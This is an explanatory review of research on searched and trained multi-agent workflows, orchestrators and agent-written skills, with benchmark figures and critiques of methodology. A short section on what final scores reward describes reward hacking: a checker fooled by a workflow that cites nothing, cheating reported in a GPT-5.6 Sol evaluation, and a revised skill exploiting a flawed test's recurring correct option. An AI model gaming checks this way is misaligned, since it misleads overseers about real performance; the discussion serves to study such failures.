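AFlow normally returns one workflow and discards the rest. In *Mining the Design Space of Multi-Agent Workflows*, Cadet, Cheng and colleagues (2026) kept them all. GPT-5.4, the optimiser, assembled workflows from six ways of organising model calls. Two smaller models, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4-nano, ran them with no tools and at most 20 calls per puzzle. A program checked every answer. About 3% of the workflows could not run, and the researchers dropped four sliding-tile puzzles that no workflow solved. Running the workflows cost about $4,454, not counting the optimiser.

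On some puzzles, the workflows of small models did far better than a single attempt by the full GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 solved 10% of navigation puzzles written in words, while the workflows solved 89% on average and the best one solved 100%. The averages for GPT-5.4 and the workflows were 3% and 36% on magic squares, and 47% and 85% on a puzzle about reordering a stack.

However, the paper's breakdown of all workflows gives lower averages of 56%, 13% and 51% for the same puzzles. The higher figures may describe only the best workflow from each search, but the paper doesn't explain the difference. GPT-5.4 beat the average workflow on 7 of the 26 puzzles according to the higher figures, and on 17 according to the lower ones.

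The best scores are also too optimistic, because each search used the same 20 examples of a puzzle to improve its workflows and to score them. Among 1,000 workflows with a 50% chance of solving each example, about 20 would solve 15 or more by luck if their errors were independent. Luck can't explain the whole gap on the navigation puzzle, where GPT-5.4-mini scored 15% on its own, slightly better than the full model. The rest of the gap might exist because both models often gave answers in the wrong format, which a clearer prompt could fix.

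Cadet and colleagues then looked for features successful workflows shared. Workflows in which agents took turns adding to a shared document averaged 23%, compared with 18% for those in which agents debated, but cost nearly twice as much to run. Workflows with longer prompts also did better, by a median of 11.8 points on searches the researchers had held back for testing. This was almost as large as the 13.5-point difference for using a shared document.

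Longer prompts may not have caused the higher scores. Workflows from later rounds tend to score higher because they descend from successful ones, and they may also have longer prompts because the optimiser kept adding instructions. Cadet and colleagues hid the round number from their analysis, but hiding it doesn't remove its effect. To measure the effect of prompt length, researchers would have to vary it while keeping the rest of the workflow the same.

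### Why the comparisons disagree

The disagreement is partly due to differences between the tasks. Extra steps seem most useful when one step can find a mistake that the next can fix. Yuan and colleagues' coding workflow runs a program on public tests, stops if the program passes, and otherwise uses the error messages to write a new version. It solved 85.0% of a set of short programming problems, while AFlow's workflow solved 75.5%. A competition mathematics problem often needs one long argument, and passing that argument between agents creates more chances for error.

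The comparisons also differ in how much computation they allow. Cadet and colleagues let a workflow make 20 calls but gave GPT-5.4 one. A fairer test would give the single model 20 attempts and a way to choose among them. The OneFlow paper comes closer to this on two benchmarks, where AFlow's workflow beat a vote among five answers by one to four points at roughly equal cost. On school mathematics, AFlow scored 93.6% for $1.13 and the vote scored 92.6% for $1.27. On a reading benchmark, AFlow scored 83.1% for $0.77 and the vote scored 79.4% for $0.61.

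Some of the largest gains come from comparisons with weak baselines. Yuan and colleagues report improvements of up to 65 points over a plain request. In the largest, a small model solved 24.7% of school mathematics problems when asked plainly and 90.6% with a searched workflow. But the same model also solved 90.6% when told to reason step by step. Their voting baseline looks faulty too. On a test of professional knowledge, taking a vote among three step-by-step answers cut the score from 77.4% to 24.3%, more likely because of a problem with reading the answers than because of the voting.

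Search probably finds better workflows for some tasks, but clearer instructions, checks and repeated attempts seem to explain more of the gain than the number of agents does. Most of these experiments used older models to carry out the steps. The gain may be smaller with current models, since many of them reason at length without any workflow.

### New tasks, new models and later changes

Hu and colleagues offer the best evidence that a workflow found by search can transfer to other tasks. They tested agents found on one set of mathematics problems on two other sets, where the agents beat human designs by 25.9% and 13.2%. The agents also did well on reading comprehension. However, all these tasks have short questions and known answers, so the results are weak evidence that a workflow could transfer from, say, medical reviews to invoices.

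Switching models can change how workflows rank. Yuan and colleagues took the best workflows from searches with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and ran them with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 100 mathematics problems. Their own top workflow solved 74%, and AFlow's solved 45%. AFlow's top two averaged 27%, so the second must have solved about 9%. The researchers didn't report how these workflows did on the same problems with the original model, so the switch may not fully explain these results. A team that switches models should still at least repeat the final test.

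None of these experiments changed a tool, an input format or a requirement after the search had finished, so they can't show whether the workflows would keep working. If the search tool in the iron review began to leave out studies, the 67% in AFlow's record would no longer describe the workflow's performance, and AFlow would not search for a new workflow by itself. Even agents that rewrite their own code need some sign that it has stopped working. If the clinic changed what it wanted from a review, the expert would have to update the 40 answers before a new search could help.

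## Experiments that train models to write workflows

Training adjusts the weights of the model that writes the workflows, which a search such as AFlow's does not. The aim is for the model to write a good workflow for a new task on the first attempt. Most of these experiments train only this model and use others to carry out the steps.

### Imitation, then trial and error

MetaFlow, built by Luo and colleagues, uses a common method. Its generator is Qwen3-8B, a small open model with 8 billion parameters. The generator receives descriptions of a task, such as school mathematics, and of each operator. It returns a single program meant to handle every question of that kind.

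In the first stage of training, the generator imitates examples:

1. A larger model, Qwen-Max, writes workflows for four tasks: school mathematics, reading comprehension and two sets of short programming problems.
2. Software runs each workflow on one or two problems and discards it if it crashes or gives a wrong answer.
3. The researchers train the generator to reproduce the workflows that remain, about 1,300 in all.

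Solving one or two problems is a low standard, but this stage is mainly meant to teach the generator to write programs that run. When the researchers trained all the model's weights on so few examples, the model kept repeating that to solve the problem it first had to understand the problem. They avoided this by training a small set of added weights instead.

The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model tries outputs and training makes the better ones more likely. Each round works as follows:

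1. Software picks one of the tasks and one of four sets of operators.
2. The generator writes k candidate workflows.
3. Software runs all the candidates on the same N problems and scores each workflow W by its success rate, R(W) = (1/N) Σⱼ 1[W solves pⱼ]. The term in brackets counts as 1 if W solves problem pⱼ and 0 if it doesn't.
4. Software calculates each candidate's advantage, A(Wᵢ) = R(Wᵢ) − μ, where μ is the mean score of the k candidates. Training makes workflows with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

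Suppose four candidates score 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6. The mean is 0.4, so the advantages are −0.2, 0, 0 and 0.2. The generator becomes more likely to write programs like the fourth and less likely to write ones like the first, while the middle two have no effect. This method is called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). Many versions also divide the advantages by the standard deviation of the scores, which here gives −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4.

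Because candidates are compared with their own group, the researchers don't need to train a second model to predict how well a workflow should perform. But if all the candidates score the same, every advantage is zero and the generator learns nothing from that round. This would happen every round with an untrained generator whose programs all crashed, which is a good reason to start with imitation.

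Using the same problems for every candidate reduces noise. Suppose half of a task's problems are so easy that every workflow solves them, and the other half are so hard that none does. If each candidate had its own random sample of ten problems, two equally good workflows would typically differ by about 0.2 because one had more easy problems. That is as large as the advantages in the example. On the same ten problems, they would get the same score. Real workflows don't agree on every problem, so sharing problems removes only part of the noise. The variance of the difference between two scores is Var(R₁ − R₂) = Var(R₁) + Var(R₂) − 2Cov(R₁, R₂). Shared problems make the scores rise and fall together, which increases the covariance and so reduces this variance without changing the average difference.

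In MetaFlow's training, the average score rose from 0.67 to about 0.88 in the first 35 rounds and then levelled off.

### Familiar tasks, a new task and a new tool

Luo and colleagues compared MetaFlow with other methods on four tasks, with GPT-4o mini carrying out the steps. They took the other methods' scores from an earlier paper instead of rerunning the methods.

| Method | Reading | Short programs | School mathematics | Competition mathematics | Average |
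| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One plain request | 81.6 | 69.5 | 89.1 | 52.2 | 73.1 |
| Vote among step-by-step answers | 83.2 | 71.3 | 88.6 | 53.8 | 74.2 |
| AFlow | 83.5 | 82.9 | 90.8 | 55.8 | 78.3 |
| MetaFlow | 82.8 | 77.5 | 93.8 | 61.0 | 78.8 |
| ScoreFlow | 86.2 | 84.7 | 94.6 | 64.4 | 82.5 |

MetaFlow was not trained on competition mathematics, yet its gain over a plain request was larger there (8.8 points) than on any of the other three tasks. Its training did include school mathematics, so the task was not entirely unfamiliar. On reading, which the generator was trained on, its workflow did slightly worse than a simple vote.

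Although the paper describes these as results from a single pass of the generator, the generator wrote 20 workflows for each task, and the researchers kept the one that did best on 50 validation problems. Generating and testing these workflows takes much less computation than an AFlow search, but it still requires problems with known answers for each new task.

A harder test combined a new task with a new operator. The questions required information from several Wikipedia articles, and the operator searched a database of articles. The generator had only a written description of the operator. Of the 100 workflows it wrote, 31 scored zero, probably because of invalid code or incorrect use of the operators. The average score was 0.29, compared with 0.46 for a simple procedure that retrieves articles and reasons step by step. The other 69 workflows averaged about 0.42, still below the simple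 procedure, so the zero scores don't fully explain the gap.

The best workflow scored 0.74. It searched for the names in the question, looked for connections between the results and searched again before answering, which is a sensible plan for such questions. But none of the first 75 workflows beat the simple procedure, so someone who used the first one generated would probably have been better off with that procedure. Someone with 100 scored questions could have found the best workflow.

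A faulty program also lowers the score more when it serves a whole class of questions. One malformed operator call gives MetaFlow a score of zero on every question in the class, whereas a generator that writes a separate workflow for each question loses only that question. Luo and colleagues give this as one reason for ScoreFlow's lead.

### Learning from pairs, single questions and failures

*ScoreFlow* (2025) trains a generator to write a new workflow for each question. Training uses preference pairs, each made of two workflows for the same question, and makes the higher-scoring workflow more likely relative to the other. *FlowReasoner* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also generates a system for each question. It first trains its generator to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek R1, a larger model, and then uses reinforcement learning with a reward based on performance, complexity and efficiency.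 The resulting systems were 10.52% more accurate than OpenAI's o1-mini on three coding benchmarks, though this compares a multi-agent system with a single model.

CapFlow, the generator that Wang and colleagues trained, also writes a workflow for each question, but it learns from groups of successful and failed workflows. It adds eight small sets of weights to a model with 3 billion parameters and activates three of them for each question. To estimate the contribution of set k, the researchers remove it and measure how much less likely the generator becomes to write a given workflow: Δₖ = ℓ − ℓ₋ₖ, where ℓ is the average log-probability per token and ℓ₋ₖ is the same average without set k. Training favours the sets with a large Δ if the workflow solved its question and discourages them if it failed.

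Without this credit signal, CapFlow's scores fell by 1.9 points on reading questions and 5.6 on science, with coding and mathematics in between. The signal shows which part of the generator helped write the workflow, but not which step of the workflow helped solve the problem.

### Rewarding progress and assigning blame

In *It Takes Workflows to Evolve Better Workflows*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to find out which part of a workflow had failed. Their system, FlowRight, has a Generator that designs the workflow, an Inventor that adds missing components, and downstream agents that carry out the steps. The researchers can train one role at a time or several together.

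Each role's reward is a weighted sum, h = w_f f + w_v v + w_e e + w_a a + w_c c. The Generator's weights in the main experiments were:

| Term | What it measures | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| f | Whether software can read the output | 0.1 |
| v | Whether the workflow is a valid arrangement of available components | 0.1 |
| e | Whether the workflow runs through to an answer | 0 |
| a | How correct the answer is | 0.8 |
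| c | A penalty for failures that began in the role's own steps | 0.1 |

A readable, valid workflow that gets everything wrong still earns up to 0.2, so training can distinguish it from one that can't run.

The blame term is c = −(steps where a failure began)/(steps the role is responsible for). Suppose the Generator designs a workflow with five steps, one of which uses a search tool the Inventor wrote. The search crashes, and two later steps fail because they needed its results. Software traces these failures back along the workflow's connections and counts only the search step. The Generator's c is −1/5 because it is responsible for all five steps, while the Inventor's is −1 because it is responsible only for the search. If half the final answer is still correct, the Generator's reward is 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.58.

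The software gets all this from the record of the run, without using another model or repeating the run. It ignores lost connections and failed steps that succeed on a later pass through a loop. It can't attribute a mistake to a role if no step fails. In the iron review's stale-question bug, every step runs normally, so c would be zero for every role and only the answer term could reflect the bug.

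The blame term also contributed less than the reward for valid structure. When Guo and colleagues rewarded only readable output and correct answers, training the Generator raised the average score by 0.07 points. Rewarding valid structure added 2.07 points, and the blame term added another 0.69. The reward for valid structure may have the same effect as the imitation stage in MetaFlow, since both teach the generator to write workflows that can run.

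### Tasks that need more than one agent

Guo and colleagues argue that the usual benchmarks are too easy to show what a workflow adds. They looked at 20 methods for generating workflows and counted 121 uses of datasets to evaluate them. In 85 of those uses, the dataset consisted of single math questions, short factual questions or small programming problems, which one capable agent can solve in a single pass.

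They also compared a workflow with a single agent on two sets of questions about long documents, giving the workflow and the agent the same amount of computation. The workflow scored lower on both sets, with 40.5% against the agent's 48.0% on the first and 33.0% against 38.0% on the second.

They therefore made existing datasets harder in three ways. They combined three or five questions about the same document into a single task, combined questions that each have their own document, or kept one question but hid the right document among others. On a harder version of the first document set, the workflow scored 51.6% and the single agent 12.3%.

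Some of the reversal comes from how the researchers made the harder tasks, which was by joining questions into bundles. The workflow scored higher on the bundles than on the original tasks, so the two versions probably differ in more than difficulty. For example, an answer to a bundle can earn partial credit if it partly matches the correct one. The workflow's advantage may come largely from splitting the bundles back into separate questions. A short loop that gave the agent one question at a time would also undo much of the bundling, but the main comparison doesn't include one. Splitting is useful for real jobs that arrive as bundles, such as a request to check 30 contracts, but it is one of the simplest things a workflow can do.

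### The scaffold and the training

The main results cover 44 combinations of dataset, method of making the tasks harder and level of difficulty. The two models have 4 and 9 billion parameters:

| System | 4-billion model | 9-billion model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single agent, no tools | 7.4% | 11.9% |
| Single agent with tools and saved instructions | 20.7% | 30.8% |
| FlowRight workflow, no training | 32.1% | 47.5% |
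| Generator trained | 34.9% | 51.4% |
| Several roles trained together | 37.1% | – |

For the smaller model, moving from a single agent with tools to an untrained workflow added 11.4 points, and training several roles together added 5.0. The scaffold (the software, components and division of labour that people designed around the model) therefore contributed more than twice as much as training. For the larger model, the workflow added 16.8 points and training the Generator added 3.9.

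Other changes to the scaffold raised the score about as much as training did. Letting the system add missing components raised the untrained score by 4.8 points compared with using a fixed set. Packaging each agent with the tools it needed, instead of listing agents and tools separately, added 3.8 points. A prompt with lessons and five examples from the system's successful runs added 1.6 points without changing any weights. Switching to the untrained larger model added 15.4 points, three times as much as joint training.

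Guo and colleagues conclude that training more roles together brings larger gains. With the reinforcement learning algorithm GRPO, training the Generator alone added 2.8 points, training it with the downstream agents added 3.1, and training it with the Inventor added 4.1. However, training the Generator alone with another algorithm, DAPO, added 3.8 points, more than training it with the downstream agents did under GRPO. The experiments used one random seed, so differences of about a point are weak evidence.

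The models that carry out the steps also limit what a better generator can achieve. When the larger model designed the workflows and the smaller one carried them out, the score was 29.6%, lower than when the smaller model did everything. A plan can be too difficult for the models that have to follow it. When a trained Generator from the smaller model worked with larger models, the score was 47.7%, about the same as with the untrained larger model in every role. This is one of the more useful results for anyone paying for the models, because a small trained model could plan for larger ones without much loss.

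### Orchestrators at larger scale

An orchestrator divides a job and assigns the parts to other agents while the job is running. It is more like an agent than like a model that writes a fixed workflow, but developers can train both in much the same way.

*Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor* (2025) describes the Conductor, a 7-billion-parameter model from the AI company Sakana that directs larger models. It learned through reinforcement learning to split a problem, write instructions for each worker and decide how the workers communicate. It can also call itself to work further on a problem. The paper reports that the Conductor outperforms hand-designed procedures and costly multi-agent systems on difficult benchmarks. The Conductor can be much weaker than its workers and still be useful, which fits the FlowRight result with a small Generator.

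The Chinese company Moonshot trained a much larger system, Kimi K2.5, to start and direct its own subagents. Starting a subagent is one of the actions the model learns to choose. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) relays Moonshot's report of up to 100 subagents and 1,500 coordinated steps.

A model rewarded for using subagents might start them needlessly. Moonshot therefore uses a "critical steps" measure to penalise parallel work that makes no real progress. If this measure works like the critical path in scheduling, it counts only the longest chain of steps that must happen in order. Three subagents that take 4, 5 and 9 steps in parallel would then count as 9 steps instead of 18, and a fourth with nothing useful to do would earn the model no extra credit.

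In *SwarmBench* (2026), a test by outside researchers, Kimi K2.5 ran more subagents at once on average than any other model. But it saved no more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. The test measures the saving by dividing how long the work would take in sequence by how long it actually took. Waiting and repeated work can cancel the benefit of extra subagents.

Kimi K2.5 is the only commercial system in the survey whose developer, Moonshot, has publicly described training the orchestrator with reinforcement learning. But Moonshot has not released enough detail about the data and methods for others to reproduce the result, so outsiders can't separate the effect of training from that of the scaffold, which Guo and colleagues could do with their small models.

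### How far the skill carries over

CapFlow offers some of the best evidence that a trained generator can write workflows for a field it wasn't trained on. Wang and colleagues trained it on reading, coding and mathematics, then tested it on two sets of science questions. Its workflows solved 41.6% of one set and 42.4% of the other. The model that carried out the steps solved 28.4% and 34.2% when prompted directly. AFlow did almost as well (41.4% and 42.2%), but needed 20 rounds of search.

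The results were weaker for competition mathematics. A version of CapFlow that had not trained on those problems solved 54.3%, barely more than a simple vote among several answers (53.7%). The paper also leaves unclear how unfamiliar the problems were. Its text describes leaving out one dataset at a time, which would keep school mathematics in the training data, but its results table suggests that the researchers left out all mathematics.

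FlowRight's gains were also smaller on less familiar tasks. Joint training added 7.3 points on the kinds of task used in training and 4.2 points on eight datasets not used in training. The 4.2-point gain is still real, since the new datasets included science, finance and chart-drawing code.

The operators may explain part of this generality. Steps such as "generate", "revise" and "take a vote" suit almost any question, and people designed them to be flexible. Wang and colleagues found the same few patterns in their most successful workflows from different fields, such as analysing a question from several angles and then combining the answers. A generator that had learned only these patterns would do reasonably well on many benchmarks, but it might still misuse an operator that files test results under a patient's name. MetaFlow's trouble with the database search suggests that specialised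 tools are harder to use.

Most of these generators have between 3 and 9 billion parameters, and their tasks are short. Cost is one likely reason. A round of reinforcement learning that tests four candidates on the same ten problems requires 40 complete runs. Claude Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per task on OSWorld 2.0. At that price, one round would cost $2,880 and a hundred rounds would cost $288,000. A team could use cheaper models or fewer problems, but fewer problems would make each score noisier.

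These experiments also do not test maintenance. Wang and colleagues leave tool sets that change to future work, and Guo and colleagues do the same for inputs that change during a run.

### What a final score rewards

In this kind of reinforcement learning, the score usually arrives only after the generator has written the whole workflow and software has run it. Yuan and colleagues point out that such a score doesn't guide the early steps. When a workflow earns an advantage of 0.2, training makes every step in it more likely, including a "revise" step that did nothing. MetaFlow's reward has no penalty for cost, so a useless step can remain as long as it doesn't lower the success rate. Gao and colleagues' reward for efficiency and low complexity should discourage such steps.

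An incomplete checker can do more harm, because it may reward the wrong workflow. Suppose workflow A is correct 70% of the time and the checker rejects all its wrong answers. Workflow B is correct 60% of the time, but the checker accepts half its wrong answers. A scores 0.70, while B scores 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.5 = 0.80. In a group of two, B has an advantage of 0.05 and A has −0.05, so training moves the generator toward the less accurate workflow. Running both on more problems would measure the scores more precisely, but B would still score higher.

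Such a mistake could be simple. In the iron review, a checker might confirm that a summary cites only studies that passed `screen`. A workflow that always returned "no suitable study found" would pass every time because it would cite nothing. The generator only has to write such a workflow once by chance for training to start favouring it, so this doesn't require the deliberate-looking cheating that METR found in GPT-5.6 Sol.

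Adding rewards for intermediate progress doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Guo and colleagues tried adding a reward, with a weight of 0.1, for workflows that ran through to an answer. This increased the smaller model's gain on coding tasks, where a program has to run before it can be right, from 2.3 points to 4.0, but cut its gain across all tasks from 2.8 points to 0.6. They had set the weight to zero in the main experiments to avoid rewarding workflows that run without errors but give wrong answers.

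They also chose not to reward plans for being coherent, because a coherent plan can still lead to a wrong answer. Their staged reward therefore checks the form of the steps and the correctness of the result, but not whether the reasoning in between is sound, an approach that works when every question has a known correct answer.

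## Experiments on tools and skills that agents write for reuse

The generators in the training experiments mostly assembled workflows from operators that people had written. An agent can also write its own components and keep them for later jobs. These may be tools, such as Python functions, or skills, which are packages of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent can load when needed.

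Suppose an agent working on the iron review discovers that the search tool returns only twenty studies per request, and writes code that fetches the rest. Making that code reusable takes five steps:

1. **Write.** The agent turns the code into a function or a set of instructions that would work for any question.
2. **Test.** It tries the result on other questions, including one with fewer than twenty studies.
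3. **Store.** It saves the component with a name and a short description.
4. **Retrieve.** On a later job, an agent has to recognise from the description that the component applies.
5. **Revise.** When the search tool changes, somebody has to correct the component or remove it.

A mistake in a stored component, like one in a workflow for a whole class of questions, can affect every job that uses it.

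### Three early systems

DreamCoder, a program synthesis system that Kevin Ellis and colleagues presented in 2021, built its library by solving as many small tasks as it could, searching the solutions for common fragments and turning the most useful ones into new functions. Roughly speaking, it tried to minimise the combined length of the library and all the solutions rewritten to use it. A ten-symbol fragment that occurs eight times takes up 80 symbols. As a function it takes up 18, ten for the definition and one for each call. A ten-symbol fragment that occurs once would take up 11 symbols as a function, so DreamCoder would leave it out of the library.

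New functions could build on earlier ones. In tasks on lists of numbers, DreamCoder learned to find the largest element, then to find the nth largest, and then to sort a list by collecting its elements in order of size. A sorting program written only in the original instructions would have been far too long for the search to find.

Voyager (2023) applied the idea to Minecraft, with GPT-4 writing the code. One model call proposed a task, such as making a stone pickaxe, and another wrote a program to do it. The program ran in the game, and GPT-4 revised it using the error messages and the game's state. When another model call judged the task complete, Voyager stored the program under a description of what it did, so that later programs could call it.

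*Self-Evolving Skills via Surrogate-Guided Solve-and-Reproduce* (2026) relays the main results from Voyager, which collected 3.3 times as many different items as agents without a skill library and reached some milestones up to 15.3 times faster. Those agents also lacked Voyager's way of choosing tasks, so the whole improvement can't be attributed to the library.

*Large Language Models as Tool Makers* (2023) divided the work between two models to save money. GPT-4 saw a few solved examples of a task, such as finding a meeting time that suits everyone, and wrote a Python function for it. It tested the function on a few more examples and added instructions for use. GPT-3.5 then used the function on new problems and did about as well as GPT-4 at a lower cost.

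All three systems could easily test a new component, either on examples with known answers or in Minecraft, where the game showed whether the agent had made a pickaxe. Minecraft's rules also stayed the same, so a program that worked once would probably work again.

### Tools for a single task

Live-SWE-agent (2025) writes tools while it is fixing a problem in a software project. For example, it might write a script that finds every call to a certain function, and use it several times before finishing the repair. Because this reuse happens within one task, the script only has to work on the project as it is now, and the agent that wrote it still has it in context.

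The survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) separates changes to the program an agent is working on from changes to the agent itself. It counts a new tool as a change to the agent if the agent keeps and reuses it, even within one task. But a good result on the task the agent wrote the tool for doesn't show that the tool will help with the next one. Zhou and colleagues recommend testing this by comparing the updated agent with an unchanged copy on tasks that weren't used in the update.

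### SkillsBench

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SkillsBench*, measured whether skills help agents do specialised work. They published the benchmark in February 2026 and have since revised it. The current version has 87 tasks in eight fields, including natural science, finance and office work, and most would take a specialist at least an hour. A program checks each result. The experiment has three conditions:

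- **No skills.** The agent receives only the task's instructions.
- **Curated skills.** The agent also has access to skills that people wrote for that class of problems. The instructions don't mention them, so the agent has to notice them.
- **Self-generated skills.** One session reads the instructions, inspects the files and writes skills, with orders not to solve the task. A fresh session then attempts the task with those skills.

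Li and colleagues tested the first two conditions on 18 pairings of a model with a harness, the software that connects the model to its tools. Curated skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. Every pairing improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points. In one task, the agent had to identify flood risks from river data. The curated skill named the statistical method that the US Geological Survey uses, and the pass rate rose from 1.9% to 68.5%.

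Only three pairings also had to write their own skills, and all three did worse than with no skills:

| Harness and model | No skills | Self-generated | Curated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

The loss was much smaller in the February version, where curated skills raised scores by 16.2 points and self-generated skills lowered them by 1.3, according to the survey *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026). The difference between versions probably reflects a new procedure as well as newer models, since the format Li and colleagues first based their tasks on could not separate the session for writing skills from the session for solving tasks.

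The measured gain from curated skills is probably larger than an ordinary user would see, because the reviewers rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference and chose skills from the best quarter of those they rated. Even so, skills lowered the pass rate on 13 of the 87 tasks, often because they prescribed a complicated method where a simpler one would have worked.

### Why the self-generated skills did badly

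Li and colleagues examined a small set of runs, chosen mainly because the conditions gave very different results. In ten of the twelve Codex and Gemini CLI runs they checked, the agent never opened the generated skills.

If most runs ignored the skills, the skills' contents can't explain much of an 11-point loss. Runs with missing scores would account for only one to three points, even if every one counted as a failure. The checked runs may be unusual, or the runs may have differed in some other way. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that self-generated skills failed to replace curated ones than that they made the agents worse.

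With Claude Code, the writing session and the solving session shared one environment. In one task, the writing session produced a correct file but saved it in a temporary folder because it was told not to solve the task. The run ended before the solving session produced anything.

Other skills contained mistakes. One stated that a 3D scan used millimetres, and the agent submitted a mass wrong by a factor of about a thousand. However, ten days after these runs, somebody changed the checker to accept the millimetre reading too, so this example is less clear-cut. In another task, on measuring vital signs by radar, the generated script's limits were too loose to catch its own implausible result, while the curated skill had included a second check.

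The clearest success came in a task on fixing an unstable web page, where the agent used the writing session to list the exact components at fault and every element that the tests would inspect. The list helped with that page but would be useless for another, so it was not a reusable skill.

The instruction not to solve the task also meant that the model couldn't learn from a complete attempt during the writing session. No outside expert supplied facts such as the standard method for flood data, so the model could draw only on its training and the files.

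### Skills from successful runs

Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MUSE-Autoskill*, tested a system called MUSE, in which an agent first solves a task and then turns the successful run into a skill. MUSE checks the skill, saves it and adds notes from later use. In a test with GPT-5.5 on 75 SkillsBench tasks, MUSE produced usable skills for 47. It then attempted each of those 47 tasks five more times, using the skill written for it.

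The scores below are averages. Lin and colleagues reported the first and last columns, and the middle column follows from them by arithmetic.

| Condition | 47 tasks with a MUSE skill | Other 28 tasks | All 75 tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No skills | 74.9% | about 0% | 47.0% |
| Human-written skills | 81.2% | about 24% | 59.7% |
| MUSE's own skills | 85.2% | counted as 0% | 53.4% |

On the 47 covered tasks, all of which the agent could already solve at least some of the time, MUSE's skills beat human-written skills by four points. On the other 28, the agent scored almost nothing without help and had no success to learn from, but human-written skills raised its score to about 24%. The self-written skills made the agent more reliable on tasks it could already solve, while the human-written skills also let it solve new ones.

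The comparison on the 47 tasks also gives MUSE an advantage. Each of its skills came from a solution to the same task it was later tested on, whereas SkillsBench requires human-written skills to cover a class of problems without giving away the solution. Lin and colleagues inspected the MUSE skills and found no stored answers, but some contained file names, folders or number ranges from the original run. They acknowledge that testing on the same task may overstate the gain.

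A heating-control task shows how a skill can fit one run too closely. MUSE solved the task in 80% of runs without a skill and 20% with one. The skill contained a calibration routine that had suited the random noise in the original run but sometimes gave unstable settings in new runs.

Counting the uncovered tasks as zero barely lowered MUSE's score, because it had scored about zero on them anyway. On a second benchmark, SkillLearnBench, which has 100 problems from 20 kinds of task, the skills MUSE wrote raised its score from 43% to 48%, while human-written skills raised it to 72%. Each problem was run only once, so the five-point gain could be due to chance.

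SkillsBench and the experiment by Lin and colleagues both tested Codex with GPT-5.5. Its score fell 11.3 points with skills written before any attempt and rose 2.7 points with skills based on successful runs. The task sets and scoring differ somewhat, but the results suggest that an agent should solve a problem before writing instructions for it.

Reuse can also save tokens. A median MUSE skill took about 364,000 tokens to write, and a run with it used about 80,000 fewer than a run without any skill. At those rates, five uses save more tokens than it took to write the skill. MUSE's skills also raised another agent's score: Hermes went from 59.0% to 82.8% on the covered tasks, although these were again the tasks the skills came from.

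### What testing and revision add

MUSE runs a skill's tests before saving it and sends failures back for repair. However, only 8% of its 50 skill packages contained tests, and 90% consisted of written instructions alone. For most packages, the main evidence of quality was that the original run had succeeded. Lin and colleagues' results therefore provide little evidence of what automatic tests contribute.

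An agent with a poorly checked skill library can do worse than one with no library. *Self-Evolving Skills via Surrogate-Guided Solve-and-Reproduce* reports that a weak model can score lower with skills refined without outside help than with no skills. The paper's method, reSolve, also tests whether an agent can reproduce a success by following the skill. It raised a model's score from 26.9% to 44.0%, starting without any human-written skills.

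Revising a skill to raise a score can also teach an agent to exploit flaws in the test. *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?* (2026) describes a set of mathematics questions in which one recurring answer option was always correct. Automatic revision produced a skill that picked that option. Accuracy rose from 11.2% to 71.5% on the 53 questions that offered it and fell from 52.7% to 43.7% on the other 71. Average accuracy across all 124 questions rose from about 35% to 56% despite that decline.

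In the same study, skills revised by the Trace2Skill method did no better on five of seven benchmarks than the short human-written skill they started from. The mathematics skill had grown to 2,603 words and nearly tripled token use. How well a skill works can also depend on the model using it. A skill that the researchers had optimised for a small model cut GPT-5.6 Sol's score on a reading task from 62.0% to 13.6%, because the larger model filled the answer field with a worksheet of extracted facts.

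More rounds of revision don't always help. *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* (2026) cites a four-round experiment on SkillLearnBench in which accuracy rose and then fell. One possible reason is misdiagnosis of the failure. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) points out that a skill can fail because its instructions are wrong or because the agent didn't follow them. If the agent ignored a correct instruction, rewriting that instruction may only make it wrong.

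### How skills change on GitHub

Skills have multiplied quickly outside the laboratory. Li and colleagues counted about two million in public collections, although the same skill can appear in more than one. In *How Agent Skills Evolve*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied how skills change on GitHub, where programmers store and share code. They collected 84,200 skills and 750,898 commits (saved sets of changes) from 7,776 projects, covering September 2025 to April 2026. They included only skills with more than three commits, so the sample leaves out skills that people published and then abandoned.

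Even in this sample, 58.5% of skills changed fewer than five times after they were created, and only 4% changed more than twenty times. The frequently changed skills usually came with scripts, documents or other files tied to a particular project. Changes came in bursts, and 83.1% came within a week of the previous one.

Huang and colleagues used a language model to label the changes that people or agents made to 5,628 of the more active skills. On samples that people also labelled, the model's labels matched theirs 82 to 91% of the time. About half of the changes improved a skill that already worked, for example by adding missing information or making it easier to find. The rest corrected faults, adapted skills to outside changes or tried to prevent future problems. About 13% of changes simplified a skill by removing duplicate instructions or unnecessary files or steps, and only about 2%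 reorganised one.

Checks received less attention. Only 35.2% of the skills included steps for verifying a result, and 49.6% explained what to do after a failure. In the active group, just 4.7% of changes were to verification steps. An agent using a skill without verification steps may still check its work, but the skill gives it no procedure for doing so.

Changes meant to improve a skill's security also did not reliably reduce the risks that scanners detected. Huang and colleagues ran two security scanners on skills before and after 876 such changes. One scanner reported fewer serious risks after 15.2% of the changes and more after 12.5%. The other reported fewer after 10.8% and more after 7.3%. Scanners can miss real improvements, but a description such as "improve security" isn't enough evidence for a reviewer to conclude that a change made a skill safer.

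Huang and colleagues refer to whoever made the changes as developers, but they did not separate commits written by people from those written by agents. Their data show that many public skills receive maintenance, but not how much of it agents do or whether agents could do it alone.

### When a growing library helps

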